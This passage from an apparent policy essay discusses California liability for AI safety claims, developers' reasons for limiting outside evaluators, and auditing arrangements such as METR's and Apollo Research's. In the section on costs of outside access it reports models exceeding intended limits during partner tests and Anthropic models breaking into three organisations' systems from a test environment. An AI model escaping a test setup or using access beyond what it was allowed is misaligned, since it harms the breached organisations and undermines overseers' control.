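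If the state wins, safety assurances will no longer be cheap talk in California, at least when they describe what a company is already doing. The claim "We test our models in a sealed environment" is true or false when the company makes it, but "We will slow down if others do" is much harder to prove false, because the company can change its mind or say that the condition wasn't met. The threat of lawsuits may also lead companies to promise less and describe their safeguards more vaguely. Duties to disclose specific facts would limit this, because a company couldn't then avoid the penalty by saying nothing.

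### What it costs to let outsiders look

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders. Publishing details of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and each additional person with access could leak information. Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had exceeded the intended limits during tests at two outside partners, partly because of how the partners had configured and controlled the tests. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations' systems from a partner's test environment.

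Giving evaluators access also has commercial drawbacks. Details of a model's architecture or training could save a competitor months of work, and staff who answer an evaluator's questions aren't building products. Even generous access may provide less assurance than it seems to. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

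These drawbacks justify some secrecy, but less than most developers keep. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and with the security firms they hire to attack their networks. An AI auditor could likewise read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, then give a full report to the board or a regulator and a shorter one to the public. Wang and colleagues found that for each of their three indicators on the security of model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

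When a developer cites security as its reason for refusing access, outsiders cannot tell whether the concern is real or the developer has something to hide. An evaluator who has seen the withheld material often can, but it can tell the public only if its contract allows. METR is allowed to explain publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI and report when the company refuses to confirm something an employee said.
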